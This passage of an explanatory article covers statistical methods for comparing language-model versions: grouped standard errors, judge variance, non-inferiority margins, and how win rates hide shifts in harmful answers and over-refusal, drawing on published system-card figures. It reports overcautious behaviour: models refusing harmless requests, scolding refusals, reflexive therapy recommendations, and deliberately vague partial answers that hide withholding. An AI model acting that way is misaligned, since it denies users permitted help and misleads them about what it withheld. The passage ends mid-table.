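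Related prompts cause the same problem. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, or a developer may translate each prompt into ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted a standard solution from the social sciences. The evaluator scores each comparison x as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie or −1 for a loss, subtracts the average score x̄, and adds up the results within each group of related prompts before squaring:

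standard error = (1/N) × √(sum over groups of (sum of x − x̄ within the group)²)

Grouping hardly changes the standard error if the prompts in a group are unrelated, because their deviations mostly cancel, but it increases the standard error if the deviations move together and add up. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated standard errors for the company's models on three tests. Grouping made them 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM, which has the same questions in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which has many questions per passage. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

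Tang and colleagues, like most users of McNemar's test, treat each comparison as independent. That is reasonable when different people vote on different prompts, but not when many of the prompts in a fixed test set are paraphrases of each other.

### Randomness in the answers

A language model can answer the same prompt well on one run and badly on the next. The measured difference between two versions therefore varies with the choice of prompts and with the answers sampled. Using more prompts reduces both sources of noise, while sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second.

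Wang found that randomness in the answers is usually the larger source of noise, so extra answers can help a lot. In one example, Wang compared two training runs of a programming model on 500 tasks. With one answer per task, z was 1.7, which is not significant. When each task's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints of each run, z was 3.5. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

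For a win rate, the evaluator would generate several answers from each version, have the judge compare them in pairs, and average the verdicts into one score per prompt. Counting each verdict as separate evidence would repeat the mistake with the two judges. Setting the models to answer less randomly isn't a good substitute. Miller warns that this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the noise between questions.

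Whether the choice of prompts should count as noise depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a developer's contract specifies 1,000 test prompts and the developer cares only about those, the only noise is randomness in the answers and judgements. A developer who wants to predict how the new version will do with next month's users also has to allow for the fact that a different sample of prompts could give a different result.

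A good check on the procedure is to compare a model with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran every model configuration twice on the same questions and measured the difference between the two runs, which should be zero apart from noise. On one set of 30 questions with six paraphrases each, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 configurations, exactly the 5% expected. Kaplan got this result by treating each question and its paraphrases as one unit. The check can't show whether a judge comparing two releases favours the new version's style over the old one's, because two runs of one model share the same style.

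### More votes from one judge

The sign test also doesn't account for the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three model judges each score 4,676 Arena comparisons using five differently worded sets of instructions. Messing then simulated an evaluator who uses one judge with one set of instructions, and checked how often the evaluator's 95% interval contained the average over all fifteen combinations. The interval did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average only 78% of the time.

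More data therefore made the intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around one judge's opinion while that judge's difference from the others stayed the same size. If a single model judge produced the 22-to-8 result, the p-value of 0.016 is good evidence of that judge's preference. Messing found that averaging over several judges reduced the error more than any other single change. An evaluator with a budget for 10,000 judgements may therefore learn more from four judges on 2,500 prompts than from one judge on 10,000.

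### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

A developer often hopes to find no difference, for example when a new version is cheaper to run and only has to be as good as the old one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that quality is unchanged, because a test on ten prompts would nearly always produce one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result can mean either that the versions are equal or that the test was too small to detect the difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which could detect improvements of about 4 to 5 points with its 400 pairs, says its non-significant results should be read as "no evidence of effect at n=400".

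Leaderboard ties can be misread in the same way. Arena calculates the best and worst rank each model could have given the margins of error, and calls two models tied if these ranges overlap. Such a tie means that the votes don't show which model is better, not that the models are equally good. It also has nothing to do with how often voters pressed "tie".

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows how badly a company can go wrong if it releases a new version unless a test detects too large a drop. Suppose the new version is 20 points worse, the company tolerates a drop of 5, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. This rule will release the version 56% of the time. A rule that requires positive evidence that the drop is within 5 points will release it less than 0.1% of the time. The first rule also gets easier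 to pass as the test gets noisier, so a company could improve its chances of a release by testing less.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the strict rule to small models trained on a public set of digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one had better average accuracy. There was too little data to prove that nothing had got worse.

### A worked non-inferiority test

The strict rule is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin, the largest loss the evaluator would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator fixes the margin before seeing the data and requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of it.

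Suppose a developer will accept a cheaper version if its net win rate is no worse than −2 points, which is a W of 49%. Here are two possible tests of it:

| | Small test | Large test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 200 | 3,000 |
| Wins, losses, ties | 4, 6, 190 | 60, 90, 2,850 |
| Net win rate | −1 point | −1 point |
| 95% interval | −4.1 to +2.1 | −1.8 to −0.2 |
| Sign test p-value | 0.75 | 0.02 |
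| Non-inferior at 2 points? | Not shown | Yes |

The interval is the net win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

standard error = √((share of decisive comparisons − net win rate²) / N)

For the large test, this is √((0.05 − 0.0001) / 3,000), or 0.41 points. The small test shows no significant difference but can't rule out a net loss of 4 points. The large test shows that the cheaper version is significantly worse, but that the loss is small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports the same combination for four models. Their scores in the two languages differed significantly by McNemar's test, but by at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10 points.

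The margin decides the outcome, so it needs to be justified. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed programming models on 542 tasks, allows a loss of 3 points. Moving from a small model to the next size up gained at least 5.2 points, so the paper argues that a 3-point loss is smaller than a difference that would lead users to choose a larger model.

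Saturation makes even a well-chosen margin easier to meet. If 99% of comparisons tie, a version that loses every decisive comparison has a net win rate of −1 point, and with 3,000 prompts it would pass a 2-point margin comfortably. The same effect appears in the sample size. For two equally good versions, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is

N ≈ 7.84 × (1 − s) / margin²

With a 2-point margin, showing that a version is no worse takes 980 prompts at s = 95% and 196 at s = 99%. This gets easier as prompts saturate because there are fewer prompts on which the version could be worse, even though detecting an improvement gets harder.

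A developer can prevent this by also setting a margin for the decisive win rate. In the large test, the cheaper version won 40% of the decisive comparisons, with an interval of 32% to 48%. If the developer had required evidence that p was at least 35%, that version would have failed.

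## Why can a win rate miss a change in refusals or harmful answers?

A developer who accepts a net win rate of −2 points, as in the cheaper-version example, could approve a version that gives more than twice as many harmful answers. On many safety tests, both versions fail so rarely that even a large change in failures affects few comparisons. A win rate can miss a change completely if the new version gives fewer harmful answers but refuses more harmless requests. It can also move the wrong way if the judge dislikes refusals.

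### From pass rates to a win rate

Suppose that every answer is simply acceptable or not, and that the judge prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one and otherwise declares a tie. The new version's answer is acceptable on every prompt that it wins and on every prompt where both versions pass. As shares of all prompts,

new version's acceptable rate = wins + both acceptable

old version's acceptable rate = losses + both acceptable

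Subtracting the second line from the first leaves wins minus losses, which is the net win rate. The lead of W over 50% is half of that, so

W = ½ + (new acceptable rate − old acceptable rate) / 2

The result is the same whether the two versions fail on the same prompts or on different ones.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4.1 with its predecessor, Opus 4, on single requests in English that clearly violate the company's usage policy. Opus 4 gave a harmless response 97.27% of the time and Opus 4.1 98.76% of the time. Harmful responses therefore fell by 55%, from 273 to 124 per 10,000 requests. Anthropic reported only the two harmless-response rates, which the formula converts into a W of about 50.7%.

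OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has similar figures for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals:

| Comparison | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Reduction | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, clear violations | 2.73% | 1.24% | 55% | 50.7% |
| o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 1.5% | 0.5% | 67% | 50.5% |
| o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, jailbreaks about violence | 0.8% | 0.1% | 88% | 50.4% |

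The largest proportional reduction produces the smallest win rate because W depends on the difference between the two failure rates, not their ratio. Even a successor to Opus 4 that never gave a harmful response would have a W of only 51.4% on this test.

The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.43 points for Opus 4 and 0.29 points for Opus 4.1. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 1.49 points has a margin of about 0.5 points.

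The decisive win rate would make the improvement easier to see, but the two published rates don't determine it. It would be 69% if the two versions never failed on the same request, and 100% if Opus 4.1 failed only on requests where Opus 4 also failed.

If a developer instead replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4, the net win rate would be −1.49 points. In a large enough test, that result would pass a margin of 2 points, even though harmful responses would more than double.

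### Opposite errors cancel

Suppose a developer tests two versions on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The new version gives 20 fewer harmful answers, but it also refuses 20 more harmless requests:

| Requests | Old version's errors | New version's errors | New wins | Old wins | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful (500) | 40 harmful answers | 20 harmful answers | 20 | 0 | 52% |
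| Harmless (500) | 10 refusals | 30 refusals | 0 | 20 | 48% |
| All (1,000) | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Harmful compliance has fallen from 8% to 4% and over-refusal has risen from 2% to 6%, but the pooled W is exactly 50%. The decisive win rate is also 50% and the net win rate is zero, so a different rule for ties doesn't reveal either change. Neither does a larger sample with the same mix of requests.

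The mix of harmful and harmless requests determines which version wins, so a developer could get either result by choosing the prompts. With 800 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and the same error rates, the new version would win 32 comparisons and lose 8, for a W of 51.2%. With the proportions reversed, its W would be 48.8%.

Two separate rates avoid this problem. The harmful compliance rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests that the model should have refused or safely redirected. The over-refusal rate is the fraction of harmless requests that the model refused. A developer needs both, because a version that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

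Anthropic reports refusals and harmful responses separately. On harmless requests that touched on sensitive topics, Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference well within the margins of error. So the drop in harmful responses doesn't seem to have come from refusing more harmless requests, at least ones this easy to recognise as harmless.

Some requests are neither clearly benign nor clearly malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Fireworks professionals could need this information, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Yuan and colleagues call such requests dual-use and report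 results for them separately. Counting them as benign or malicious would change that group's rate without any change in the models.

### One dangerous answer and thirty better sentences

A win rate weights every comparison equally. Suppose a new version wins 31 of 1,000 comparisons because its wording is slightly better, loses one because it gives working instructions for making a poison, and ties the rest. Its W is 51.5% and its p is 97%, but few people would call it the better version.

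Reporting a separate rate of harmful compliance solves only part of this, because that rate counts a mildly insulting joke the same as the poison. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a model grade the harm of unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the consequences could be and how likely they were.

An evaluator can combine such grades by giving each level a weight. Suppose the old version has eight low failures and two moderate ones, while the new version has four low failures and one high one. With weights of 1 for low, 10 for moderate and 100 for high, the old version scores 28 and the new one scores 104, which is worse even though the new one has half as many failures. If the weight for high is 20 instead, the new version scores 24, which is better than the old version's 28. No statistical method can determine the right weight, so an evaluator should publish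 the number of failures at each level and let readers apply their own weights.

On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, Yuan and colleagues found that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only each model's unsafe answers, so they could mislead as Arena's recovery scores did, because a model that eliminated only its mild failures would look worse. But GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so it gave fewer moderately or highly harmful answers in total as well.

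A higher failure rate can also be less alarming if the failures are mild. OpenAI found that the faster version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on requests for sexually exploitative content. Its researchers then read the answers and judged that they broke the rules but were of low severity. That may well be right, but readers can't check it because the system card doesn't give the number of failures at each severity level.

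### When one version refuses and the other answers

The conversion formula assumes that the judge always prefers the harmless answer. Let h be the share of comparisons between a harmless and a harmful answer in which the judge picks the harmless one. Then

W = ½ + (2h − 1) × (new acceptable rate − old acceptable rate) / 2

When h = 100%, this formula is the same as the earlier one. When h = 50%, the change in safety has no effect on W, and when h is below 50%, the safer version loses. If a judge always preferred the harmful answer, Opus 4.1's W against Opus 4 would be 49.3%.

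The best evidence on how voters treat refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, where users write a prompt, read two answers and vote. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that was right 88% of the time on held-out examples. It distinguished between ethical refusals (such as declining to explain how to hack a computer), technical refusals (such as having no access to current prices) and answers with a disclaimer.

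Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied the rest. Ethical refusals won 8%, lost 51% and tied 41%. They won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. The penalty for an ethical refusal remained about 37 percentage points after Pasch adjusted for answer length and which models were competing.

These figures don't show that voters reward harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and many of those were about topics such as edgy jokes or cheating in video games. A voter who rejects a refusal there may be punishing over-refusal, as a good judge should. Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, winning 11% and losing 43%. On prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15% and lost 34%. They still lost more often than they won, but a model can answer a sensitive question safely, and Pasch didn't check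 whether the winning answers were harmful.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 480 participants a series of requests with a reason for making them, and collected 3,840 ratings of the responses. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants preferred full answers whether the assigned motive was benign or malicious. However, they were only playing a role, and a request for jokes is far less serious than one for a weapon.

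People can prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

Users' follow-up behavior points in a similar direction, though less uniformly. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) searched conversation logs for near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. Among the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely in seven and had no clear effect in the other six. This design comes closer to isolating the effect of the refusal than Pasch's comparison of votes, since the prompts are nearly the same. But neither a vote nor another message shows whether the model was right to refuse.

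### Model judges are kinder to refusals

A developer who replaces human voters with a model judge may get a different verdict on the same refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons:

| Type of refusal | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | Human voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
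| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |
| Technical | Human voters | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 34% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 29% |

(The last column is calculated from Pasch's rounded percentages.)

GPT-4o let ethical refusals win nearly four times as often as voters did, partly because it declared far fewer ties. Splitting the missing ties evenly between wins and losses would have added 11 points to the refusals' wins without changing W. GPT-4o's W for ethical refusals was also 12 points higher than the voters', and this difference does reflect more favourable judgments. For technical refusals, the two W values are almost the same, so GPT-4o seems to have judged only ethical refusals more favourably.

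Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that the judges may favor refusals because of their safety training, although the data don't establish the cause. Pasch also does not treat the human votes as the correct standard. Both judges are from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Still, the result makes a comparison unreliable if the judge changed between releases. A version that refuses more could appear to have improved only because GPT-4o replaced the human voters.

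### When both versions refuse correctly

On clearly harmful requests, both responses are harmless in most comparisons. For Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, this was true of at least 96% of requests. If the judge still picks a winner, its choice depends on tone, length or whether the response suggests an alternative.

Such votes can outweigh the difference in safety. Suppose the judge declares a tie on nine tenths of the pairs in which both responses are harmless. On the other tenth, it prefers Opus 4's response 60% of the time, perhaps because its refusals are warmer. Per 100 requests, Opus 4 then gains a net 1.9 votes from style, while Opus 4.1 gains a net 1.5 from safety. Opus 4.1's W would be 49.8%, although it gives fewer than half as many harmful responses as Opus 4.

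Researchers at Anthropic had a related problem with some of their early preference ratings for harmlessness. For the 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues paid workers to chat with models and choose between two responses at each turn. In conversations about ordinary tasks, the workers picked the more helpful response. In a separate set of conversations, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues trained models to predict these choices, leaving out ties and the weakest preferences.

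A model trained only on the harmlessness choices did much worse than chance at predicting which response was more helpful, and the reverse was also true, which is a strong reason to keep the two ratings separate. But the harmlessness rating was also flawed, because a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, which left little incentive in training for anything better. Some versions began recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

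In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) changed the instructions for workers comparing models. If two responses were equally harmless, workers now had to prefer the one that explained its objections over the more evasive one. Under this rule, the harmlessness Elo score of a model trained to be both helpful and harmless fell late in training, even though its harmfulness on an absolute scale from 0 to 4 kept falling too. Bai and colleagues suspect that the Elo score fell because the model had become more evasive.

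A developer who saw only the Elo score would have concluded that the model was becoming more harmful, but that score had started to measure manners as well as harm. The absolute scores measured harm, though imperfectly. They came from a model trained to predict workers' ratings, they covered only 64 prompts, and different workers may have used the scale differently.

### What preferences add to a pass rate

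Defenders of preference ratings can reply that how a model responds also matters. A curt refusal counts the same toward a pass rate as one that explains the risk and helps with the legitimate part of the request. Once nearly every response passes, most of the remaining differences are of this kind, and a pass rate doesn't measure them.

Users' reactions support this argument. Pasch found that ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of added length. Zheng and colleagues found that giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding explanations to occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with those refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

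OpenAI's work on safe completions shows how an evaluator can measure both safety and the quality of a refusal. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow, instead of answering in full or refusing outright. In training, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. So an unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one gets little.

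Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They graded each response as safe or unsafe, then graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4. In one experiment, they trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. On malicious requests, the two were about equally safe, so a safety pass rate would have missed that the second model scored more than a point higher on helpfulness.

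They also asked people to compare o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. Reviewers rated the safety of each response and separately voted for the more helpful one:

| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | W for GPT-5 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated safe | 85% | 90% | 52.5% (converted) |
| Voted more helpful | 32% | 56% | 62% |

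GPT-5 Thinking did better on both helpfulness and safety, so combining the two would have given the same winner. But its net lead was 24 points on helpfulness and only 5 on safety. If it had trailed by 5 points on safety instead, its lead on helpfulness could easily have hidden that loss in a single vote. The reviewers also cast such a vote, choosing the response with the better balance of helpfulness and safety, and they clearly favoured GPT-5 Thinking. That result is informative because Yuan and colleagues also published the safety ratings.

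The helpfulness vote included pairs in which one response was unsafe, so a harmful answer could win. An evaluator who wants to compare only the quality of acceptable responses can remove every pair with an unacceptable response before calculating W. The two failure rates and the severity counts cover the removed pairs.

Evaluators can grade each response instead of voting for the better one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that runs from a direct answer to a refusal in which the model scolds the user and blocks even safe related requests. Unlike a win rate, such a scale can show that both versions' refusals have become harsher.

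Preference votes also don't show whether users can tell that a model has withheld something. The refusals that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked best were partial answers that were deliberately vague and never told the user that the model was holding anything back. A voter may prefer such an answer because it doesn't look like a refusal. An evaluator who cares about honesty would have to check separately whether users notice the omission.

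## How do developers compare safety once the old tests are saturated?

Separate rates for harmful compliance and over-refusal keep opposite errors from cancelling out, but these rates can also saturate. When both versions pass more than 99% of a test, it has little room to show an improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached this point on some of their tests and written new ones, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means that a model got a better score on a set of tests that somebody built.

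### OpenAI's hard prompts and ordinary prompts

OpenAI's standard test prompts models for content that the company's policies forbid, such as hateful text or illicit advice. Another model grades the answers, and the score is the share that contain nothing disallowed. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's recent models were scoring close to 100%. The company concluded that the test was no longer useful for detecting incremental changes, and planned to stop publishing it.

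The replacement, Production Benchmarks, is a set of long conversations in several languages that first appeared with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI initially described the conversations as representative of real traffic. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead describes them as challenging examples and says the set was built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. Failure rates on the set therefore don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

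OpenAI evaluates ordinary use separately, with representative prompts. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. An automatic labeller then checked the new answers for violations.

The two methods give very different figures for harassment. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the Production Benchmarks, but OpenAI estimates that only about 0.056% of its answers in ordinary traffic would be flagged for harassment. If a successor halved both rates and the two versions never failed on the same conversation, a developer would need about 260 hard conversations or about 84,000 ordinary ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These sample sizes come from the formula for recorded ties.

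The hard set is much better for telling two versions apart, but the representative set is the one to use for estimating how often users will get a bad answer. A new version could fix half of the hard cases and barely change the rate of bad answers in ordinary traffic, if the cases it fixed are rare there.

The representative estimate could miss a model that gradually leads users towards harmful material, because GPT-5.5 wrote only the last answer in each conversation and GPT-5.4 had written the earlier ones. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's real answers with new ones that GPT-5.4 wrote to the same kind of conversations, the violation rates should have matched but didn't always. OpenAI says that in earlier research it could still predict whether a release would cause a very large increase in violations. That makes the method useful for warning of such increases, but not for measuring small changes.

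For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has added simulated users who reply to what the model writes. Graders check every answer in the conversation, not just the last, which covers some of what the representative set misses.

### GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.5

OpenAI published these pass rates on the Production Benchmarks:

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
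| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 did worse in six of the nine categories. OpenAI calls the two models "on par" and says most of the declines are not statistically significant, but it doesn't identify the exceptions or give the number of conversations in each category.

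Readers can't judge the drop on extremism without knowing how many conversations the category has. If it has 40, GPT-5.5 failed three and GPT-5.4 none, and the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. If it has 400, GPT-5.5 failed 30 and GPT-5.4 none, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

The drop on hate was a grading problem. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. This was worth checking, but a developer who investigates only the scores that look bad will correct errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them, such as a grader wrongly passing harmful answers.

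The results also depend on whether developers count errors by claim or by response. On conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

### The same model seven weeks apart

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model, and on 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated it to respond better to people in distress. The addendum sets the version of 15 August beside the updated one, on the same tests. These are some of the pass rates:

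| Test | 15 August | 3 October | Change in failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health (new set) | 27.3% | 92.6% | −90% |
| Emotional reliance (new set) | 50.7% | 97.6% | −95% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% | −44% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 72.0% | 80.0% | −29% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | +12% |
| Jailbreaks about violence | 94.2% | 96.8% | −45% |

OpenAI wrote the mental health and emotional reliance sets for this release and ran the August version on them afterwards. If it had published only the October scores, 92.6% and 97.6%, readers could not have told whether the update made any difference.

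The pass rate rose by an average of 56 points on the two new sets and by 5 points on the eleven older categories. Much of that difference must come from the update itself, since OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these situations. But OpenAI also built the new sets around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, so the selection trap applies. Running the August version on the finished sets should remove most of the effect of luck, but sets built from old weaknesses will contain few examples of new weaknesses.

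The addendum also gives no over-refusal rate. A version that answered every mention of sadness with only a helpline number might do well on all these tests. The scores are strong evidence that OpenAI repaired a known fault, but they don't show whether the repair made the model worse in other ways. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

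### Claude Mythos Preview and the drug questions

Anthropic's standard safety tests pair clearly harmful requests with harmless ones on sensitive topics, as in the comparison of Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added an experimental, higher-difficulty version of each. It then ran all four tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives these results:

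| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests: harmless responses | 99.27% (± 0.07) | 97.84% (± 0.12) |
| Harmless requests: refusals | 0.71% (± 0.07) | 0.06% (± 0.02) |
| Harder harmful requests: harmless responses | 99.19% (± 0.11) | 99.14% (± 0.11) |
| Harder harmless requests: refusals | 0.04% (± 0.02) | 0.02% (± 0.02) |

In the first row, Mythos Preview fails about three times as often as Opus 4.6 (2.16% against 0.73%), a difference far larger than the margins of error. That row alone is not enough to conclude that the newer model has become less careful in general.

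Almost all of the difference comes from one category, requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of these, and Opus 4.6 to less than 5%. If a gap of over 20 points in this category adds only 1.43 points to the overall gap, the category makes up at most about 7% of the test. If we use 7%, 25% and 5% as approximate values, both models failed on roughly 0.4% of everything else.

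Anthropic had only just added this category. On the older categories alone, the two models would have looked about equal. The overall rate depends on how many drug questions Anthropic chose to include. With the same round figures, doubling their share to 14% would have widened the gap from 1.4 points to 2.8.

The models score about the same on the harder set, which has no drug questions. Their scores differ by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.16 if the two errors are independent, so Mythos Preview is at worst about 0.2 points behind. This is good evidence against a general decline, but only in English and for the categories in the set.

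The restriction to English matters because the gap between the models depends on the language. On the standard test, Opus 4.6 failed on 1.63% of harmful requests in English and 0.29% in Arabic, while Mythos Preview failed on 2.36% and 2.10%. The newer model therefore failed 1.4 times as often in English but seven times as often in Arabic. Anthropic correctly points out that Mythos Preview's results hardly vary between languages, but Opus 4.6's results do vary.

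The higher-difficulty requests don't seem to be harder for these models, either. In English, Opus 4.6 failed on 0.81% of them, half its rate on the standard requests. The missing drug questions explain part of the difference. Still, both models score above 99% on the higher-difficulty set, so it is already saturated.

The refusal rates changed in the other direction, with Mythos Preview refusing less than a tenth as many of the standard harmless requests as Opus 4.6. An evaluator who pooled the two standard tests into one error rate would find Mythos Preview better if fewer than 31% of the prompts were harmful, and Opus 4.6 better otherwise. On these figures, Mythos Preview would be the better choice for a company whose staff never ask about drugs, while a service for teenagers should check the drug category first.

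### What changes besides the model

A reader tracking safety over several years has to take scores from several system cards, and much can change between cards.

Developers replace saturated prompts with new ones. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI dropped the jailbreak test on which GPT-5 Thinking had beaten o3 and replaced it with one in which an attacker adapts over several turns. As a result, no one can use published figures to compare GPT-5.5 with those earlier models on the old test. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats.

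Developers also revise the policies that define a failure. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic merged its tests on child grooming and sexualisation into one to match an updated internal policy. After a policy change, the same answer to the same prompt can go from acceptable to unacceptable.

Graders change as well. Anthropic's grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm has new criteria, including whether the model refers people to crisis services. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, shows Mythos Preview at 94% on these conversations and Opus 4.6 at 64% in the same chart. Anthropic notes that its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because the evaluations have changed. Using the score from Opus 4.6's own card instead would mean comparing two graders as well as two models.

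A new scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a corresponding bonus. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1. Its answers were about 1,300 characters longer, and after the adjustment it trails by 50.9 to 57.7. OpenAI recalculated the scores of all the older models in the table, so readers can see both rankings. If it had applied the new rule only to GPT-5.5, that model's lead over GPT-5.4 would have shrunk from 2.5 points to 0.8.

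In its system cards, OpenAI compares a new release with the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions it launched. According to the October addendum, a mental health comparison with "GPT-5 Instant" could start from a baseline of 27% or 93%, depending on the version. The latest version is the right baseline for users who are about to switch, but it understates progress since launch if OpenAI has been improving the older model in the meantime.

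Finally, a product's safety depends on the instructions given to the model as well as on the model itself. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and says it largely fixed this by changing the instructions they receive on its website, claude.ai. A model can therefore do worse than its predecessor on a test even when the product does not. Customers who build on the model directly don't get those instructions and would have to write their own.

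OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those from earlier cards unless the scores appear in the same table, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### Running both versions on the old set and the new one

The remedy is to keep the old test exactly as it was, write a new one, and run both versions on both. Here is an invented example with failure rates on harmful requests:

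| Test set | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
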